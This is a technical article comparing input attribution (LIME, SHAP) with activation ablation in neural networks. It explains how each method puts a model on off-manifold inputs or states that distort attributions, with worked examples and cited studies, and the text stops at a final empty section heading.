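# Off-manifold perturbation in input attribution and activation ablation

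## What do input attribution and activation ablation have in common?

Input attribution and activation ablation are both ways to find out what a machine-learning model's output depends on. In input attribution, an analyst changes parts of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt, and scores each part by how much the output changes. The best-known methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. In activation ablation, a researcher leaves the input alone, overwrites the output of an internal part of the network as it runs, and measures the change in the final output. Ablation is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn.

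Critics often complain that LIME and SHAP query the model on inputs that never occur in real data. Ablation can likewise put a network in a state that no real input produces. How far the complaint applies to ablation depends on how similar the two procedures are, and mechanically they are very similar.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A trained model is a function $f$. It takes an input $x$, perhaps the fields of a loan application or a stretch of text, and returns an output $f(x)$, perhaps a probability of repayment or a score for every possible next word. A neural network computes this function in steps, its layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and hands on another list, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. One can cut the network after any layer and write

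$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the activations at the cut and $g$ for everything that comes after. So $g$ is a model in its own right, and the activations are its inputs. Much of the comparison between attribution and ablation rests on this small identity.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network in terms of a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons.

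An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and what a head does is move information from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, the head gives each token $j$ that it can draw on a weight $A_{ij}$, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

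Training fixes the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, while the weights $A_{ij}$ vary with the text. Each head adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can replace one head's term without changing those of the other heads in the same layer. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can replace separately, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction in activation space. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

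### The natural distribution

A model can produce outputs for many inputs that never occur in use. A loan model with fields for age and years of employment returns a score for any pair of numbers, including an age of 30 with 36 years of employment. The inputs that do occur in use make up the model's natural distribution. They occupy a small region of the space of possible inputs, and researchers loosely call this region the data manifold. An input outside it is off-manifold, or out-of-distribution. Each value in an off-manifold input may be ordinary on its own, as in the loan example, where only the combination of age and years of employment is impossible.

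The natural distribution of activations at a given place in a network consists of the activations that natural inputs produce there. Like the natural distribution of inputs, it fills only part of the available space. Elhage and colleagues give some direct evidence for this at the very start of the residual stream, where token embeddings in models with a large stream lie mostly within a small fraction of the dimensions. Later layers write into the remaining dimensions, so this finding does not carry over to the middle of the network. We can still expect gaps there because all the activations in a run come from one input through one set of weights. Two heads that respond to the same word, for example, will tend to vary together, much as age and years of employment do.

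### One formula for both

The shared recipe is to choose a part, replace its value, rerun the model and record how the output changes, averaging over several replacements if there are several. In symbols,

$$\Delta_S(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[f(x;\, S \leftarrow r)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of parts to replace, $q$ is the distribution that supplies the replacement values $r$, and $f(x;\, S \leftarrow r)$ is the output when the parts in $S$ take the values $r$ and everything downstream runs as usual. The parts are input features in attribution and model components in ablation.

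Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loan model gives a score of 0.72 to a 30-year-old applicant with 6 years of employment. To find the contribution of employment, the analyst keeps the applicant's age and other fields and substitutes the years of employment of three other people from the records: 2, 10 and 36. The model returns 0.66, 0.78 and 0.30, which average 0.58, so employment gets an attribution of 0.72 − 0.58 = 0.14. Without the 36-year draw, the average would be 0.72 and the attribution zero, so the entire attribution comes from an impossible applicant, a 30-year-old with 36 years of employment.

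*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a language model the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome". To test a single attention head, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the head's output with the saved one, and all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 6 in the unaltered run and by 2 in the altered one, so the head's effect is 4. With only one replacement, no averaging is necessary. But the residual stream now contains a Louvre term in a sum that otherwise comes from the Colosseum prompt, and possibly no prompt would produce that sum.

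The formula leaves the analyst to choose what to put in place of the original value ($q$) and which parts to replace together ($S$). The analyst must also choose which output to record, such as a probability, a difference of logits or a loss, but this choice doesn't affect the states the model enters.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds the same structure in 26 existing input attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. It describes each method as a rule for removing features, a choice of model behaviour to measure, and a way of summarising the effects. Some removal rules set features to zero, some blur them, and others replace them with draws from the data. These draws can ignore the features that were kept (marginal sampling, as in the loan example) or depend on them (conditional sampling). Activation ablation has similar removal rules. Zero ablation sets $r$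 to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation takes it from a run on another input.

The choice of $q$ also determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activations for the Colosseum prompt encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes whatever it encoded about any of these. Replacing its value with one from the Louvre prompt changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while using a value from an Italian version of the prompt would instead identify the components that track the language.

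The obvious policy for $S$ is to replace parts one at a time. This takes little compute. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that the language model BERT has 144 heads, so 144 evaluations cover them all. But the policy fails in a simple case, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an OR gate. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one changes nothing, so both heads score zero even though the answer depends on the pair. Testing every combination would catch this, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the number of forward passes as $2^n$ for $n$ components, which is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for BERT's heads. The same problem had come up with features in input attribution, and researchers who worked on components borrowed the solutions developed there.

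### Borrowed methods

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, that feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution (which scores training examples by their influence on a prediction) all rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and differ mainly in what they score. Occlusion, an early method that covers patches of an image with grey squares, corresponds to causal tracing, which corrupts a run and then restores one activation at a time. SHAP corresponds to Neuron Shapley, and LIME to component regression.

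Gradients can approximate both methods. An analyst can estimate the effect of replacing an input feature without rerunning the model, by multiplying the change in the feature by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Attribution patching does the same for an activation, using the difference between its values in two runs as the change. This saves much computation, but Arora and colleagues warn that the estimate can be an unreliable substitute for the real intervention.

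Other work also connects the two methods. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings activation patching, circuit analysis and several related techniques under one causal formalism. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists LIME among the methods this formalism unifies. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses a single algorithm to find interactions among input features, training examples and attention heads, and AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) presents ablation as the idea behind all three uses.

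Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the fields grew up separately, have their own aims and good practices, and may do better apart. They support their own view by classifying the methods. This shows that the calculations match, but methods with matching calculations could still differ in how much we should trust them. They list heavy computation, results that vary between runs, and the lack of agreed evaluation as the main shared difficulties. If the parallel is as close as they claim, off-manifold states belong on that list too.

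**Neuron Shapley.** Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, carried the Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, over to the internals of image classifiers. Their components are filters, small pattern detectors that a vision network applies across an image. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ the network's accuracy when only the filters in $S$ work normally. (In this formula $S$ holds the parts that stay, not the parts to replace.) The value of filter $i$ is

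$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

the average gain from adding the filter to every possible subset of the others. In the OR-gate case each head gets one half: it adds everything when its partner is absent and nothing when its partner is present. The formula is the only one that gives zero to parts that never matter, equal values to interchangeable parts, and values that add up when performance measures do.

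Ghorbani and Zou fix each filter they remove at its mean output over a set of validation images, though they call this "zeroing out" the filter. They chose the mean because, unlike zero, it preserves the average signal leaving the layer. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, so they estimated each filter's value by sampling random orderings of the filters, and concentrated the samples on filters near the top of the ranking. Fixing the 10 highest-valued filters cut test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Fixing 20 random filters made no difference.

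The random comparison rules out the idea that any 20 replacements would wreck the network. But the top 20 may still do so much damage partly because fixing them at their means pushes later layers unusually far from their normal states. The Shapley formula also depends heavily on abnormal networks. It gives every subset size the same total weight, so about half of the average comes from networks in which more than half of the filters are fixed at their means. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou count further contributions as zero once a network's performance falls below a threshold.

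**Component regression.** Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did for components what LIME does for features. LIME switches features on and off at random, queries the model each time, and fits a linear model to the results; the coefficients are the explanation. The component version, COAR, ablates random subsets of components and fits

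$$f(x;\, S\ \text{ablated}) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i,$$

with one weight $w_i$ per component for each input. In one of their experiments the network was a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 filters. For each test image they zeroed the weights of a random 5% of the filters, recorded by how much the correct class led its nearest rival, and repeated this 100,000 times.

They then checked the fitted weights against fresh random ablations. Predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores obtained by ablating one filter at a time. Two methods adapted from integrated gradients, an input-attribution technique, did poorly in all three vision networks tested, so a method that works on inputs does not necessarily work on internal components. The weights were also useful for editing the classifier. Ablating eight filters lowered its accuracy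 on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

Shah and colleagues write that ablation shifts activations off-distribution in a systematic way rather than removing a component, and they aim to predict how the output responds to that shift. A correlation of 0.65 is a real success at predicting further ablations of the same kind, but it does not measure how much a filter contributes when nothing is ablated.

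### Where they differ

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP only require submitting inputs and reading outputs. An outside auditor can apply them to a model that a company offers as a service, and the same code works for a decision forest or a transformer. Ablation requires access to the model's internals, because the researcher has to overwrite a value partway through a run and let the computation continue. Zhang and colleagues call component attribution inherently model-specific because the researcher must first decide what the components are, and another architecture will have different ones.

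Off-manifold combinations are also harder to recognize inside a model than in its inputs. A loan officer can see that a 30-year-old with 36 years of employment is absurd, but nobody can tell by looking at the vector an attention head has written, often 64 or 128 numbers before its final transformation, whether it fits with the rest of the residual stream. Ablation also changes more than the chosen part. In the loan example, age stays at 30 when employment changes, but the layers after an ablated head recompute from the altered stream, and their outputs may become unusual too.

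The two literatures also tend to make different claims. Kadem and Zheng class SHAP as a post-hoc method, one that describes a model's behaviour without necessarily revealing the underlying mechanism, but they present head ablation as causal evidence about the mechanism itself. Because the claim about ablation is stronger, the state in which a researcher observes the network matters more.

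## Which unrealistic inputs do LIME and SHAP create, and how do they distort attributions?

LIME and SHAP both depend on what a model outputs when some features of an input are missing. Most models can't run on an input with gaps, so both methods fill the gaps with substitute values and run the model on the result. In their standard forms, neither method requires this mix of original and substitute values to resemble real data.

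### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts a person can recognize. These are words in a text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. LIME then explains a single prediction $f(x)$ in four steps.

1. It draws a random mask $z'$, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per part. It picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
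2. It turns the mask into an altered input $z$, by deleting the words marked zero or greying out the superpixels, and runs the model to get $f(z)$.
3. It gives this output a weight that falls with the distance $D$ between the altered input and the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. After many masks (5,000 in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples), it fits a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$. To keep the explanation short, it first selects a small number of parts and fits only those. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

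Deleting "not" from "The plot is not bad" leaves an ordinary English sentence, "The plot is bad", but deleting "plot" leaves the ungrammatical "The is not bad". LIME gives both deletions the same weight, about 0.96 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, because for text $D$ is the cosine distance between word counts. This weight depends on how close an input is to the sentence being explained, not on how closely it resembles real sentences in general, so it gives little protection against off-manifold inputs.

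Unrealistic inputs don't always ruin an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. The training data confirmed the problem, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Because the classifier ignored word order, the broken grammar left by deleting words couldn't affect its predictions, though it can affect those of a language model that processes whole sentences.

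### The Shapley value and SHAP's value function

SHAP replaces LIME's coefficients with Shapley values. It uses the formula that Ghorbani and Zou used for filters, with features in place of filters and a value function $v(S)$ in place of the network's accuracy. Here $v(S)$ is the output that the method assigns to the model when only the features in the set $S$, called a coalition in game theory, are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when the feature's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

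The formula leaves $v$ open. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known values. This is hard to compute, so they then offer two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, marginal sampling gives the same average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

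If the model is also linear, a single run with every missing feature set to its mean is enough. In practice, people use SHAP mainly on non-linear models with dependent features, where neither assumption holds. Setting features to their means can also produce individually impossible values, such as 0.5 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

Lundberg and Lee's most general algorithm, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weight. For $n$ features, a mask that keeps $s$ of them gets the weight

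$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that replaces either one feature or nine, and about 0.0014 to a mask that replaces five. It cannot give less weight to inputs that differ greatly from the original, as LIME does, because the Shapley value depends equally on what a feature adds to a nearly empty coalition and what it adds to a nearly full one.

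### Hybrids in text, images and tables

In text, LIME's deletions leave fragments, and SHAP's marginal sampling would put words from one document into the slots of another. In images, LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and marginal sampling splices pixels from two pictures. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Some pixels of one digit stay in place and the rest come from other digits, so the results look like scattered strokes rather than numerals.

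Hybrids in tables are less obvious because every cell can hold a legitimate value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes how they arise in census data. Many models represent a category such as occupation with yes/no columns, one for each occupation. LIME changes these columns independently, so a person can end up with two occupations or none. An analyst can set LIME to treat occupation as a single feature, but LIME still draws the new occupation without regard to the person's age or education. Kernel SHAP combines cells from the explained row with cells from a background row. Patel's set-up used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, so one explanation can use up to 60,000 spliced rows.

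### Three functions that agree on all real data

A small example shows how much these rows can matter. Suppose two binary features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only real inputs are then (0,0) and (1,1). The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ all output 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so no test on real data could tell them apart.

To explain the output at (1,1), SHAP needs four values. With nothing known, it averages over real inputs and gets $v(\emptyset) = 1/2$. With both features known, $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. With only the first known, it keeps $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ at random, which gives an impossible input half of the time:

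$$v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(1,1).$$

The value with only the second feature known has $f(0,1)$ in place of $f(1,0)$. The three models now come apart.

| Model | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (0, 1/2) |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/4, 1/4) |

For any model with the correct outputs on the two real inputs, the algebra reduces to

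$$\phi_1 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big].$$

So the differences in attribution come entirely from inputs that never occur. If the output is a probability, each attribution stays between 0 and 1/2. Outputs such as logits have no fixed range, so a model with $f(1,0) = 9$ and $f(0,1) = 0$ would get attributions of 2.5 and −2 while matching the others on every real input.

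Conditional sampling gives attributions of (1/4, 1/4) for all three models. If either feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, so the calculation uses only real inputs. But this also gives 1/4 to $x_2$ in the model $x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$. Defenders of marginal sampling argue on causal grounds that (1/2, 0) is right for that model, because changing $x_2$ alone would not change its output.

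Frye and colleagues show that the ambiguity is general. If $n$ features all derive from a smaller number $d$ of underlying quantities, real data satisfy $n - d$ equations, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ in the example. Adding a multiple of any of these equations to a model's formula doesn't change its output on real data, but it may change the marginal Shapley values.

### What determines the outputs at impossible inputs

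In the example, a formula fixed the output at (1,0). A trained network has no training data at such points, so something else must determine the output there. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) base their objection on this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

Hase and colleagues base their argument against unusual inputs on what people expect an explanation to reflect, which is how the model learned to treat features as evidence. At inputs far from the training data, the output depends heavily on the random initial weights and on the model prior, meaning the tendencies that the architecture and training settings build in before any data is used. An explanation that uses such outputs therefore includes influences that its readers don't expect. They call this social misalignment. They reject an older argument, which holds that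 we cannot tell whether an output fell because information was removed or because the input became unusual. For a single trained model, they reply, there is nothing to separate, because the features changed and this changed the output.

They illustrate this with a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The explanation replaces the word with MASK, a placeholder token that never occurs in the sentiment data, and measures the word's importance as its score minus the score for MASK. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs both score "excellent" at 0.95, but one scores MASK at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. The word's importance is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, though both runs learned the same thing about the word.

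The choice of replacement affects how severe this is. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models, from ten random seeds each on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (judging sentiment). They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways:

- blocking the network's attention to the removed tokens
- replacing them with MASK
- deleting them and closing the gap
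- setting their embeddings to zero
- averaging the predictions over replacements from a generative language model

Accuracy served as a proxy for how far the altered inputs lay from the training distribution. Blocking attention and inserting MASK gave the highest accuracy. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than MASK with BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention with RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging over generated replacements was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

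That last result is odd, since this is the only one of the five methods that fills the gaps with plausible words. It probably reflects a flaw in the proxy more than in the method. Accuracy falls when an input is strange, but also when it contains new, contrary evidence. If a generative model replaces "dull" with "charming", the sentence is natural, but the classifier will no longer predict the original label. The comparison is more convincing for the four methods that add no new words.

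Hase and colleagues also made inputs with missing tokens familiar to the model by adding copies of the training texts with most tokens removed. This lowered average test accuracy across six datasets by only 0.7 points. Before the change, a random search on SNLI could find sets of 5% to 50% of the input tokens that left BERT about 1.5 points more confident on average than the full input did. After the change, the same search found sets that left it about 15 points less confident than the full input did. Apparently, it had been easy to find fragments that pushed the original model's confidence to an extreme.

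This is good evidence that the scores depend on how a model handles fragments, but it doesn't directly show how wrong the original explanations were, because the retrained model is a different model. Hase and colleagues point this out when they criticise the older argument.

### How often the attributions are wrong

Frye and colleagues built synthetic datasets in which the correct attributions are known, so that errors can be counted. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden bit, so they were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features.

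With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was hardly any noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The failure rate was far lower with conditional sampling across the range of noise levels.

A coalition might keep features 6 to 10 of an outlier, all close to 1, and take the other fifteen from a random record. About half of the time, those fifteen are close to 0. The detector then receives a mixture of values near 1 and near 0 and flags it as an outlier, even though none of the five faulty features came from the point being explained. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the detector's outputs on the spliced inputs, which were distributed very differently from its outputs on real data.

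An outlier detector is close to the worst case for marginal sampling because it is designed to react to unusual combinations of feature values. The error rates probably don't carry over to a classifier whose output changes smoothly between real data points, but they show that a model can be perfectly accurate on its task while most of its explanations are wrong.

Frye and colleagues found a different distortion in real data. They trained a network to tell younger from older abalone (a shellfish) using eight physical characteristics, including four weights and three lengths. They then averaged each feature's Shapley values over the dataset to get a global value, which should represent the feature's share of the model's accuracy. Under marginal sampling, one feature received a large negative value, as if the model would do better without it. The weights and lengths are tightly correlated, so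 nearly every splice describes an animal with impossible proportions. Under conditional sampling, the global values remained positive.

In another experiment, they predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. Conditional Shapley values for a single model matched these results, while marginal values did not. This is weaker evidence against marginal sampling, because retraining measures how much information a feature carries about the answer, which may not be what an analyst needs to understand what one fixed model computes.

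For an MNIST digit classifier with 98% test accuracy, marginal sampling spread the attributions thinly across the image, while conditional sampling concentrated them on the pen strokes. Under marginal sampling, nearly all of the contribution came from coalitions that kept most of the pixels. When more pixels were replaced, the network's outputs were no longer informative, so the Shapley formula averaged over many runs that contributed almost nothing.

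### Does conditional sampling avoid the problem?

In the three-function example, conditional sampling completely removed the dependence on impossible inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that conditional sampling is still vulnerable when inputs are rare rather than impossible.

They compare a baseline version of $v$, which fills in missing features from one fixed input such as all zeros, with marginal and conditional versions. To illustrate the baseline version, they imagine a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". Blacking out parts of a dog photograph would then measure this tendency along with what the classifier learned about dogs.

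Yeh and colleagues propose a test of robustness. Take two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ that may differ substantially only where the data density $p$ is low, so that

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Suppose the difference between two models' outputs, multiplied by the data density, is at most $\epsilon$ at every input. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the outputs can still differ by 1 where the density is 0.01. A value function is robust if its results for the two models never differ by more than a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. The baseline value function is not robust because it evaluates the models on hybrids of the input and the baseline, which can lie where the density is almost zero and the outputs can differ widely. The conditional value function is not robust either, because it averages over inputs that share the known values and divides by the probability of those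 values. If the known values are rare, such as an applicant's age of 97, this division magnifies differences that the density had kept small.

One test used census data and two income models that gave the same prediction for over 99% of test people. Under the baseline and marginal versions, the attribution to sex fell sharply from the first model to the second, ending below zero. Under a conditional version, it fell by more than half. Patel notes, citing earlier work, that someone can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what drives its decisions.

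Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output at each hybrid by the density there, so impossible inputs contribute nothing. In the three-function example, with (0,0) as the baseline, this gives every model the attributions (1/4, 1/4). The method also passes their robustness test, and the attribution to sex barely changed between the two income models. But the attributions now describe the product of output and density, so a pixel can score highly because it makes a picture more typical, even if it doesn't affect the predicted class. On ImageNet photographs, removing the top-ranked pixels reduced the classifier's output somewhat faster when the plain baseline version ranked them, which suggests that the new method reflects the model less closely.

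### How common the problem is in 2026

Researchers have known about these problems for years, but the standard tools still produce hybrid inputs by default. Patel used the default marginal versions of LIME and SHAP and acknowledged that this limited his conclusions.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, give an example where the hybrids change which feature ranks first. A loan model's inputs include an applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) determined by age. For a rejected 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, about 0.23. The calculation included running the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage was "older". When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations consistent with the database, the attribution to life stage fell to zero and age became the top feature. They used every coalition and every background row, so sampling error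 can't explain the difference. The exact zero is specific to this example, which uses a small illustrative table and doesn't show how often the top feature would change elsewhere.

SHAP is the standard tool for explaining why a malware detection model flagged a file, according to *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026). The model's features include byte frequencies, text strings, section layouts and lists of imported functions, all taken from the same program. Packing a program, which compresses or encrypts its code, changes many of these features at once. A hybrid of two files might combine the byte pattern of a packed file with the import list of an unpacked one.

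Mohseni and colleagues prove that marginal sampling changes the distribution of inputs whenever the groups of features are statistically dependent. Even slight dependence satisfies this condition, so the proof alone doesn't show that the hybrids lie far from real files. They also measure dependence between the groups in three malware datasets and conclude that marginal sampling usually produces off-manifold hybrids. They don't recommend conditional sampling as a replacement, because it splits the credit for one useful feature equally among all its redundant copies, including copies that the detector never uses.

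Users may also find explanations based on less realistic inputs easier to read. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, includes a variant that draws each missing feature separately, so even the substitute values may be inconsistent with each other. In the three-function example, this changes the attributions for $x_1x_2$ from (1/4, 1/4) to (3/8, 3/8), because the starting average now includes impossible inputs. According to the audit, this variant worsens the off-manifold problem, but participating analysts rated its explanations the clearest.

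## Which unnatural states do zero, mean and resample ablation create?

Like LIME and SHAP, ablation must replace what it removes. Zero, mean and resample ablation use different replacements, and each takes a network outside its natural distribution in a different way.

### The average and the deviation

Let $c(x)$ be a component's output on input $x$, and let $\mu$ be its average over a reference set of inputs. Every output then splits into two terms:

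$$c(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

The average $\mu$ is the same for every input, so everything the component passes on about the particular text or image is in the deviation $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average and replaces the deviation with the one from another input, $x'$.

| Ablation | New output | Change in the output | Average squared change |
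|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $-\delta(x)$ | $V$ |
| Resample | $c(x')$ | $\delta(x') - \delta(x)$ | $2V$ |

Here $V$ is the average of $\lVert\delta(x)\rVert^2$, and the last row assumes that $x'$ is a random draw from the reference set.

Suppose a component outputs a single number, 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. Then $\mu$ is 10 and $V$ is 1, so the average squared changes are 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. The size of a change is a poor guide to how natural the result is. Mean ablation makes the smallest change but inserts a 10, which never occurs, whereas resampling always inserts a 9 or an 11, values the component does produce.

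### Zeroing a head that carries no information

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Because the head's output is constant, it carries no information about the input, and mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged. Zero ablation removes the 100 and can badly damage the model's performance.

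For example, suppose that a second head adds a number $u$ between 0 and 5, which depends on the text, to the constant head's 100. A neuron in the next layer subtracts 100 from the total and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In a normal run, the neuron outputs $u$. When a researcher zeroes the constant head, the total is at most 5, so the neuron outputs zero for every text. The network loses information that came from the second head, but zero ablation would count this loss in the constant head's score.

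Constant output is plausible for attention heads because a head's attention weights always add up to one, so it usually writes something to the residual stream even when the text contains nothing relevant to move. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer uses it, so removing a large constant magnifies all the other terms. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning as an activation. That is true of heads, but many networks have neurons for which zero is an ordinary value, because they output exactly zero whenever their input is negative.

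Bhargav and Gu found heads that seem similar to Nanda's example. They trained a three-layer transformer, with eight heads in each layer, to continue sequences in which every term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, such as 1, 3, 7, 15. When they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with averages over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these outputs depend little on the input. The error would also rise little if the outputs varied in ways that later layers barely use, though the structure of the heads' weight matrices also suggested nearly constant outputs. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the outputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the network needs it.

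Researchers still use zero ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed sets of roughly five to ten heads in two reasoning models to find out which heads matter for mathematics and science problems. One set contained heads they had linked to trivia questions. In the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing this set lowered the scores on all four benchmarks to 0.00. The intact model had scored 30.0 and 26.6 on two years of the mathematics competition AIME, 66.2 on AMC, another mathematics competition, and 18.6 on the science benchmark GPQA. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia heads slightly lowered the AMC and GPQA scores but raised the AIME scores from 40.0 and 43.3 to 50.0 each, gains of three and two problems out of 30.

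The smaller model's scores of zero look like a general breakdown, because a model that had only lost some factual knowledge would probably still solve a few competition problems. The heads may supply information that all four benchmarks require, or a constant that later layers need on any text. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation of the same heads would have kept the constant and helped to distinguish these explanations.

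### Averages that never occur

Some components switch between two values. Suppose a component outputs −1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and +1 when it is plural, and that both are equally common. Its mean output is 0, which it never produces, so mean ablation inserts a value that represents neither singular nor plural. SHAP's shortcut of setting features to their means has the same problem.

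Later layers may also respond to such a value in ways that no real sentence would cause. Suppose that one neuron in the next layer fires when the switch is positive and another when it is negative, each with a strength equal to the size of the signal. On every real sentence exactly one of them fires, with strength 1, so their total is always 1. Mean ablation sets the switch to 0, which preserves its average, but then neither neuron fires and the total drops to 0. This can happen wherever the following layers are non-linear, because the output for an average activation generally differs from the average of the outputs.

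With more than two clusters, the average can be far shorter than any natural value. For example, a head might copy a name from earlier in the text by writing one of 100 vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If all the names are equally common, the average vector has length 0.1 and contains a hundredth of each name's vector. It lies almost as far from every natural value as the zero vector does.

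Mean ablations of the same head can also remove different information, because the average depends on the reference set. Over prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the head's average still encodes that the text is in English and concerns a location, so mean ablation preserves that information. An average over general web text lacks most of it, so mean ablation removes it.

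### Natural values in unnatural combinations

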